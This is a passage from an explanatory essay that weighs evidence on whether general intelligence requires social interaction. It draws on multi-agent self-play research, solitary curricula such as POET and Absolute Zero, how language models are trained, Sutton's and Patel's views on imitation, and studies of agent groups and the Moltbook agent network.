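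This is a clear example of an autocurriculum, and it includes cooperation. Teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a hider working alone, and teams of three locked 36% more. But Baker and colleagues doubt that a seventh stage was possible in their arena.

They then tested whether the agents had learned anything general. They trained the hide-and-seek agents a little further on each of five new tasks in the same simulated world. For comparison, they trained some agents from scratch and others that had previously been trained with a curiosity reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

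| Task | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|
| Remember how many boxes went left and right behind a wall | Slightly worse than curiosity |
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both |
| Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Build a shelter round a cylinder | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slower |

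The last result is the most surprising, because hiders had built shelters in hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents could reuse what they had learned to notice but not their skills, which were too closely tied to the original game. The advantages on the other tasks were small, and most are based on three training runs. The comparison also leaves out the strongest solitary alternative, which is an agent trained alone on a sequence of increasingly hard tasks.

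In its XLand project (2021), DeepMind tried to train more general agents. The agents trained in simulated 3D worlds, where a program kept generating new single-player and multiplayer games and selecting ones that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent. After playing about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, the final agents could make some progress on every generated test game except a handful that people couldn't manage either. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues count XLand among the successes of arms races between agents. But the agents had both other players and a task generator, so we can't tell from this result which of the two made them more general.

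### From poker to mathematics

More recent experiments test whether playing games can improve a language model's reasoning about other things. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a model play noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker and a simple negotiation game. The same model played both sides, and its reward depended only on the result. They then tested it on eight sets of non-game questions, mostly in mathematics. The table shows the average scores for a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base.

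| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Imitating 25,000 games by a stronger model | 39.7 |
| Self-play at poker only | 43.4 |
| Self-play at all three games | 44.5 |

Poker may help with mathematics because both reward certain habits of reasoning. Two of these, working through cases and calculating expected value, have little to do with understanding other people. A poker player who holds the lowest card and faces a bet loses one chip if she folds and two if she calls, so she should fold. A model can solve some equations by going through the cases in the same way. When another model labelled reasoning from late in training, it found this habit in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematical solutions. It found calculations of expected value in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions.

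Self-play also did better than training against fixed opponents, as the theory of autocurricula predicts. When the model trained against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play. Its performance collapsed when it trained against an opponent that moved at random. In self-play, the model faced a slightly earlier version of itself and won 50% to 52% of the time throughout, so it always had something to learn.

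The benefit depended heavily on the model. A version of Llama gained only 2.0 points, and a model already trained intensively in reasoning gained 1.4. The comparisons are between different opponents, or between playing and imitating, so they test which kind of interaction works best. Liu and colleagues mention another study in which training on single-player visual games also improved mathematical reasoning.

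A changing opponent isn't always better than a fixed one. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used games in which four to six players talk, vote and try to work out who belongs to a hidden team. After some initial imitation learning, they trained Qwen3-4B in three setups, where it controlled one player on a team, a whole team, or both teams. In the first two, the opponent was always the same larger model.

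All three methods worked about equally well at first. With longer training, controlling a single player gave the best results on games the model had not practised. It raised the model's win rate from 39% to 54% on these games and from 33% to 81% on games it had practised. But when He and colleagues repeated the training, the win rate on unpractised games rose to 51% and then fell to 38%, no better than before training. Across 17 varied games, the model improved at hidden-role games but showed no detectable improvement at most others. It had learned to share information, check claims and coordinate votes, which are useful social skills but don't amount to general intelligence.

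Dharna and colleagues tried to widen the range of strategies that self-play finds by having a language model, GPT-4o, write them as computer programs. In a game of tag, the pursuer was fast but turned slowly, while the evader was slower but could turn at will. The model wrote 250 programs for each side, using the results of earlier contests. The most successful version of the method also kept a varied collection of strategies, so that promising ideas weren't discarded before they were good enough to win.

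In a control condition, the language model kept writing new programs without being told how the previous ones had done. It still produced strong pursuers, and the differences between the best programs from each method were not statistically significant. Dharna and colleagues think this is because the model's training data already covered such problems extensively, in textbooks and published code. Competition can't add much if the learner starts with good solutions.

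In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to comparing social and solitary training on equal terms. They had a larger model play two-player games against itself, then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate its reasoning and moves. They trained other copies to imitate the same larger model on the three SPIRAL games or on non-game reasoning problems, using the same amount of text. They then tested the copies on 13 sets of questions.

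| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| The three SPIRAL games | 60.6 |
| Reasoning problems that weren't games | 60.8 |
| 29 families of games | 62.5 |
| 29 families of games, then self-play | 64.9 |

With three games, examples with an opponent and examples without one produced nearly the same results. A greater variety of games beat the non-game problems by 1.7 points, and the model improved more as the number of game families grew. An equally varied set of solitary problems might have done just as well. The matched comparison also involved imitation, so it doesn't directly test what a learner gains from its own contests. The last row includes such contests but also extra training, so the further rise doesn't by itself show that having an opponent helped.

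Li and colleagues created new games because researchers on earlier self-play projects had found that their main limit was the supply of games, which is the problem problem again. An opponent keeps one game interesting for longer, but somebody or something still has to supply the next one. Li and colleagues used language models to write 26 new games and programs to check that the games worked as described.

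### Endless challenges without an opponent

Curiosity is the simplest way for an agent to keep learning alone. An engineer can reward the agent for reaching situations it has rarely met or for encountering events it failed to predict. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues used such a reward to beat the average human score in Montezuma's Revenge, a one-player game in which ordinary reinforcement learning had achieved very little.

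Rewarding an agent for novelty is difficult because almost anything can be new. When Baker and colleagues rewarded an agent for unfamiliar positions of boxes, it moved the boxes a great deal. When they also counted the boxes' rotation and speed, it moved them much less, because it now had so many trivial ways to find something unfamiliar. An agent that seeks surprise might even watch static on a television indefinitely. A designer therefore has to decide which kinds of novelty matter, whereas hide-and-seek gave agents a reason to move boxes without anyone specifying that boxes mattered.

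Another solution is to generate environments that suit the learner. In 2019, Rui Wang and colleagues introduced POET, which trained simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses. It made small random changes to existing courses and kept the new ones that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also moved walkers to other courses if they did better there. Some walkers learned to cross courses that walkers trained directly on those courses failed to master. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) uses the word "autocurricula" for methods of this kind, though the walkers did not interact with one another.

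A year later, Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues had a learning program design the environments. It built mazes that two learners each explored alone, and its reward was the second learner's score minus the first's. If both failed a maze or both solved it easily, the reward was zero. This favored mazes that were possible to solve but that the first learner hadn't yet mastered.

Agents trained alone in this way can become quite general. In 2023, Jakob Bauer and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent in a successor to XLand, again choosing tasks near the limit of its ability. It adapted to new single-player tasks about as quickly as people did. They also trained some agents on cooperative tasks, but the comparison with people didn't depend on that training.

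Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the idea to language models. One model writes short programming puzzles and then tries to solve them, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. If the model solves a puzzle in a fraction s of its attempts, its reward for having written the puzzle is:

1 − s, if s is between 0 and 1

0, if s is exactly 0 or exactly 1

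A puzzle earns 0.9 if the model solves it one time in ten, and nothing if the model always or never solves it. The method used no puzzles written by people, although the model had already learned from a lot of human text. The method raised one coding model's average score on mathematics tests by about 15 points. That is more than the gains in SPIRAL, but the models and tests were different, so the figures don't show which method is better.

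These solitary methods also have limits. Rosseau and colleagues point out that even when a program generates the tasks, suitable rewards take a lot of work to create. Absolute Zero avoids much of that work, but only for problems whose answers a computer can check. POET generates only obstacle courses. Self-play has a similar limit, though, because the rules of the game determine what agents can discover.

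### Does a copy count as company?

The comparison between social and solitary learning depends on what counts as another agent. In *SPIRAL*, one network plays both sides of a poker game. Each side sees its own card, chooses its own moves and wins when the other loses, so the game has two agents. Because they respond to each other, the game is a social interaction, even though only one network is trained.

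If an agent's copy counts as a social partner, self-play is evidence that social interaction helps. But an agent that had always been alone could set up a chess match in its own memory and get better at chess without ever meeting an independent mind. Social interaction would still be useful in practice, though the claim that an isolated machine could never become generally intelligent would be much weaker.

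If playing against a copy of oneself doesn't count as social interaction, then AlphaGo Zero learned alone and still became better than any human at Go, a game people had studied for thousands of years. That would be harder to reconcile with the social view. Either way, a copy shares the learner's blind spots. KataGo played an enormous number of games against itself without discovering the weakness that a different program later exploited.

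The same choice arises for task generators, and researchers describe them inconsistently. *SPADE* (2026) describes "a single model" that proposes problems and solves them, and earns a reward for problems it solves only some of the time. *π-Play* (2026) also has a model set itself questions, with one part as examiner and another as student, but calls this multi-agent self-play.

POET's random changes have no goal, so they aren't the work of an agent. The maze designer does seem to meet the definition of an agent, because it acts to earn a reward and adjusts to how well the learners do. The part of Absolute Zero that writes the puzzles seems to meet it too. But if every system that adapts its tasks to a learner counts as company, the claim that learners need company becomes much easier to defend but much less interesting, because it no longer implies that they need anything like a rival, a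 friend or a teacher. Paquette's definition, which makes neurons social, has a similar effect.

It may be more useful to ask whether the learner has to understand the other agent. In poker, it helps to know that an opponent often bluffs. In a maze, the learner only has to find its way past the walls, whether a program placed them to defeat it or they were placed at random. Both kinds of training can keep presenting problems slightly beyond the learner's current ability, but the maze gives it no practice at dealing with other agents.

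## Do language models show that intelligence needs other minds?

The most general artificial systems acquired most of their knowledge from text written by millions of people, but during most of that training nobody responded to their output or corrected it. Both sides of the debate can therefore cite these systems as evidence, those who think intelligence is social for the reliance on other people's writing and those who disagree for the lack of interaction.

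### Reading, feedback and practice

A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which it repeatedly predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in existing text. Suppose the text is "The tide comes in twice a day" and the model has reached "a". It gives every possible next word a probability, then receives a penalty:

penalty = −log₂ p

Here p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The penalty is 1 if the model gave "day" a probability of 1/2, and 3 if it gave "day" 1/8. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce such penalties.

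Training a language model on text is social learning without social interaction, because the people who wrote the text don't respond to the model's guesses. Like Paquette's reader with a Chinese book, the model has to work out the language with nobody to explain the words, but it still learns a great deal from patterns in how people use them together. Much of the text also records interaction, such as interviews and arguments on internet forums, so the model learns from conversations it didn't take part in.

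Developers usually then train the model on human feedback. In a method that Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022, people compare several answers to the same request. A second model learns to predict their preferences by giving each answer a score, r:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the second model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Training then adjusts the language model to write answers with high scores. People see and respond to only a small share of its answers at this stage, and the second model scores the rest.

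Developers also train models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model tries to solve an equation or write a program, a computer checks the result, and the model gets a reward if the result is correct. No other agent needs to take part, though people usually choose the problems. This is similar to a student working alone through a book of exercises with an answer key.

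| Training | What the model learns from | Does anyone respond to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text that people wrote for other readers | No |
| Human feedback | People's preferences between its answers | Yes, but mostly through a second model |
| Checkable problems | Whether its answers are right | No, unless the task includes other agents |

After training, a language model may talk to people constantly, but those conversations usually don't change its weights. So if language models are generally intelligent, an agent can become generally intelligent with very little interaction.

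### Are language models generally intelligent?

In a *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current systems are generally intelligent. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence as basic literacy and conversation, expert performance in several fields, and revolutionary scientific discovery. They think the best language models have reached the first two, and that few people reach the third.

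Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes some of their replies to objections. They argue that a system doesn't need to set its own goals, because we could call the Oracle of Delphi intelligent even if it only ever answered questions. It doesn't need a body, because we would call an alien intelligent if it talked to us only by radio. And it doesn't matter that models need far more examples than children do, because a chess player who took ten years to reach master strength is as good as one who reached it in a year.

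Several philosophers objected in the comments there. Tim Maudlin imagined an enormous look-up table with a suitable reply to anything a person might type. It would pass any typed test, but he thinks only the people who made it would be intelligent. Will Conner suggested that general intelligence may require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations. Chen and colleagues accept that current models don't do this independently. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what people can do, then dismiss the demand for physical skills as biased towards humans. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence".

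If general intelligence is the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, how a system achieves them doesn't matter, so Maudlin's table would count as generally intelligent if someone could build it. Conner's objection is also somewhat weaker under this definition, because an agent can pursue goals that somebody else gave it. Story's objection is harder to answer, because a system that can write a proof but can't tie a knot fails at many kinds of human goals. But as Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue, generality comes in degrees, and current models have enough of it to be relevant here.

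### A new kind of library

Maudlin credits the table's answers to the people who wrote them. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about language models in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They think we should see large models primarily as a technology that lets people use information other people have accumulated, and they consider the debate about models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". They compare large models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, a coauthor, calls language models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval" in a note on his website (Shalizi, 2025).

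A later essay by Farrell and Shalizi, *AI as Social Technology*, calls it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. If that is right, language models aren't minds, and we can learn little from them about what a mind needs. They show that people can do more with access to what others know, which nobody in this debate denies.

The comparison with a library fits pretraining well but reinforcement learning less well, because in reinforcement learning a model can get a reward for a solution that nobody had written down. A system can also be both a cultural technology and an agent. A program that writes code, tests it and fixes the errors chooses actions to reach a goal, even if it learned to program from other people's code. Farrell and colleagues could accept this, since they say only that we shouldn't view large models *primarily* as agents.

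One way to test the comparison is to give a model a problem whose answer isn't in the library.

### A game with no other players

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions. The player has to try things, see what changes, work out the aim and achieve it. The games have no opponents or teachers, so they come close to testing general problem-solving without social interaction. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was about 0.5%.

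In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with its Standard harness, the software it uses to connect models to the games and compare them on equal terms. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with another harness that included OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. How well the model solves these games therefore depends a good deal on how it keeps track of what has already happened.

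This is hard to explain as information retrieval alone. A library might contain general advice about games, but not the rules of an unfamiliar one, so Astra, playing alone, had to learn something from the results of its own moves.

Astra may not have been able to acquire this ability alone. Its training included a vast amount of human text, which may have taught it what goals and obstacles usually look like. People also designed the games for other people to solve. But the models that scored below 1% in March had learned from human text too, so learning from it is not enough. To find out whether it is necessary, researchers would have to train a comparable system without human text and test it on the same games.

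### Imitation and experience

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks relying on human text is a mistake. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models mimic people, who have a model of the world, but don't acquire one by doing so. He said they can predict what a person would say, but "they don't have the ability to predict what will happen."

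Sutton thinks that intelligence requires a goal and that predicting the next word doesn't count as one because it changes nothing in the world. He also thinks predictions have to be tested against what happens. Someone who expects rain learns she was wrong when the sun comes out, but training on a weather forecast only tests a model's predictions against what the forecaster wrote.

Patel replied that children learn by imitation too. Sutton disagreed, because babies wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them how. Patel then brought up Henrich's argument that people have to copy skills too complicated to work out alone, such as seal hunting in the Arctic. Sutton accepted this but called imitation "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". He thinks understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

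In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 conversation with investors, Sutton gave more weight to other people. He called learning from others "extremely important", but said that school isn't part of the essence of intelligence. A teacher can tell a pupil that the capital of France is Paris, but not how to move her muscles to say it. Javed, his former student, added that if he moved his own mouth exactly as Sutton does, he would make a different sound.

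The pupil does have to learn the movements of speech by trying them. But she could babble for years without discovering the name of a city, which she learns from other people.

Sutton also argued that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it, so an agent can never finish learning. He called this obvious, because the world contains many other agents. He told the investors, for instance, that he cared what was going on in their minds, and that no simulation could supply that. But he also mentioned the friction and wear in a robot's motors. His argument doesn't depend on other agents, because even an agent alone on an island would face a world too complex to learn completely.

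In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel replied that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous with each other. He describes imitation as reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts for one token (a word or piece of a word), and the model gets a reward based on how well it predicted that token. But, as Sutton had pointed out in the interview, a model's guess during pretraining doesn't affect the rest of the text, whereas a move in a game changes what the player sees next.

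Patel's better argument is that imitation makes learning from experience possible. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and each step has 100 options, only one of which is right. A model that chooses at random will find the proof about once in 10^40 attempts, so it will almost certainly never get a reward to learn from. If reading other people's proofs has taught it to choose correctly 80% of the time, it will succeed about once in 87 attempts, which gives it rewards to learn from through reinforcement learning.

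Imitation also provides more information than a reward for the final answer, because the model gets a correction at every token during pretraining. As Patel points out, a model rewarded only for a correct final answer learns very little from each attempt, even one that runs to tens of thousands of tokens. A result that is simply right or wrong carries at most one bit.

But Patel doesn't think human data will always be necessary. He expects that somebody will probably invent a method that starts with no human knowledge and outperforms the best earlier systems. He borrows a comparison of human data to fossil fuels, which people needed to get from water wheels to solar panels but may not need afterwards. He also notes that AlphaGo became superhuman after learning partly from human games, and that AlphaZero then did better without them.

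The two therefore disagree more about how to build intelligence than about what it requires. Both think an agent could learn without human examples, but Patel thinks the examples are the practical way to start. Sutton said in 2026 that prior knowledge and new learning need not conflict in principle, but that in practice people who value human knowledge tend to neglect learning.

The ARC-AGI-3 result gives Patel some support, because a system that began with imitation went on to learn from its own moves. Sutton can reply that this learning doesn't last. A model may use what happened earlier in a game or conversation, but its weights don't change, so it doesn't build on a lifetime of experience. Javed mentioned two exceptions from Cursor, a programming software company, which updates its models based on what many users do.

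### Arguing with oneself

Even a model working alone may reason in a way that resembles a conversation. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied this in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering. The "society of thought" in the *Science* article by Evans and colleagues comes from this research, and Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote both papers.

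The researchers gave 8,262 problems to these two models and to several others without such training. They used another language model to look for signs of dialogue in the reasoning, such as questions followed by answers, changes of perspective and disagreements. After adjusting for the length of the reasoning, they found that DeepSeek-R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely than a related model to ask and answer questions, and 21.3 points more likely to change perspective.

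The researchers then tried to find out whether such behaviour improves reasoning. In a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, they identified an internal feature that is active around expressions of surprise like "Oh!". They changed its strength while the model played Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, one can make 32:

(30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32

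Strengthening the feature raised the model's success rate on 1,024 puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8% and increased all four measured kinds of conversational behaviour. Reversing the feature's effect lowered the success rate to 23.8%.

This is good evidence that the feature matters, but weaker evidence that conversation does. When the researchers strengthened randomly chosen conversational features, accuracy was only about 4 percentage points higher than with randomly chosen non-conversational ones. Most of the large improvement may therefore have come from something specific to surprise, such as noticing that an approach has failed, which a person can do alone.

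In another experiment, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown with this reward:

reward = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format

The model was rewarded for answering correctly and for laying out its reasoning and answer as instructed. Over 250 training steps, its success rate rose from almost zero to about 58%. Its reasoning also came to include more self-questioning and more conflict between ideas, although the training did not directly reward dialogue.

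Before reinforcement learning, the researchers also had some models imitate solutions written as conversations between characters and others imitate monologues. Both sets of solutions covered the same problems and reached correct answers. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the Qwen model that had imitated conversations solved about 38% of the puzzles, compared with 28% for the one that had imitated monologues. With a small Llama model, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. However, a Qwen model that had imitated neither eventually caught up with the one that had imitated conversations.

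Some of what the researchers counted as dialogue needn't be social. "Wait, that can't be right" counted as a conflict of perspectives, but people also say it to themselves when checking a sum. Pretraining had also exposed the models to a great deal of human conversation, so reinforcement learning may have strengthened a pattern they had already learned. A system trained without any conversation might learn to check its work another way.

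Kim, Lai and colleagues leave open whether such a model simulates a group or a single mind simulating a group. Either way, one model produced all the reasoning, so the results are compatible with the view that an agent can reason well alone.

### When several models work together

Separate agents might help more, because they can divide the work and catch one another's mistakes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with groups in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave single agents and groups similar amounts of computation.

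The groups worked in four ways. In independent groups, the agents worked separately and a program combined their results. In centralised groups, a coordinator assigned the work and combined the results. In decentralised groups, the agents discussed the task with each other. Hybrid groups had both a coordinator and some discussion. The table shows average success rates.

| Task | Single agent | Best kind of group | Worst kind of group |
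|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

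Across all the tasks, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but the results varied widely between tasks. Financial analysis suits a group because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. Planning in Minecraft is usually better left to a single agent. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, then used much of its budget on messages.

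Interaction between the agents explains only part of the benefit. In financial analysis, groups whose members never communicated achieved about 70% of the best group's improvement over a single agent. Most of the gain could therefore have come from covering more material. But in the web and Minecraft tasks, groups that communicated did much better than those that didn't. Communication seems to have offset some of the harm from dividing the work, though in Minecraft it would have been better not to divide it.

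The researchers also estimate that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This is only a rough guide. On the office tasks, a single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time, yet decentralised groups did slightly better. The researchers' full statistical model also predicted only about 37% of the variation in performance in results they hadn't used to fit it.

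*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) examines group size among agents building web applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger groups, while total token use kept increasing. Because this measures only token use, it doesn't show that eight agents build the best applications.

On the practical claim, these results suggest that working in a group helps agents when a problem divides naturally into parts and can hurt when it doesn't. They are weaker evidence about how general intelligence develops, because every agent had finished training before it joined a group.

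### Millions of agents on a social network

Agents might influence one another more if they could interact freely for longer. Moltbook, launched in late January 2026, is a social network where only AI agents can post, comment and vote. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that the site had more than 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments. Many of the agents also work outside the site as personal assistants or programmers.

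*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether the agents became socialised, meaning that sustained interaction with other agents changed their behaviour. It measured how similar two posts were by turning each into a list of numbers representing its meaning.

They first checked whether agents responded to votes. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and looked at the agent's next ten posts. For each agent, they calculated:

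net progress = (change in distance from unpopular posts) − (change in distance from popular posts)

Agents on Moltbook seem to have ignored the votes on their posts. If an agent's posts move 0.02 closer to its popular ones and 0.03 further from its unpopular ones, its net progress is 0.05, which suggests that it is learning what others like. On Moltbook, net progress clustered around zero, and the results were almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random.

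They then checked whether an agent's posts influenced the agents that commented on them. They compared up to 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting with up to 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no closer than the earlier ones to the post it had commented on, and the result was much the same for posts from the same day that the agent hadn't commented on. No lasting group of influential agents emerged either. When the researchers asked on the site who the influential users were, the agents disagreed and often referred to users or posts that didn't exist.

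This may have more to do with the agents' instructions than with their ability to learn. *Form Without Function* (2026), a later study of Moltbook, found that strict rules in the instructions changed behaviour overnight, while agents largely ignored softer guidance. It also found that agents hardly ever argued and rarely returned one another's attention. It suggests the agents lacked real goals, lasting memory and social motives, although Li, Li and Zhou list Moltbook's agents as having memory.

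Moltbook therefore shows that putting agents in contact isn't enough to make them learn from one another. It is weak evidence against the view that interaction is important, because most of the agents kept writing much as they had before, and by a strict definition that means there was little interaction. The hide-and-seek agents did change in response to one another, but they scored points for doing so, while agents on Moltbook got no comparable reward for paying attention to replies.
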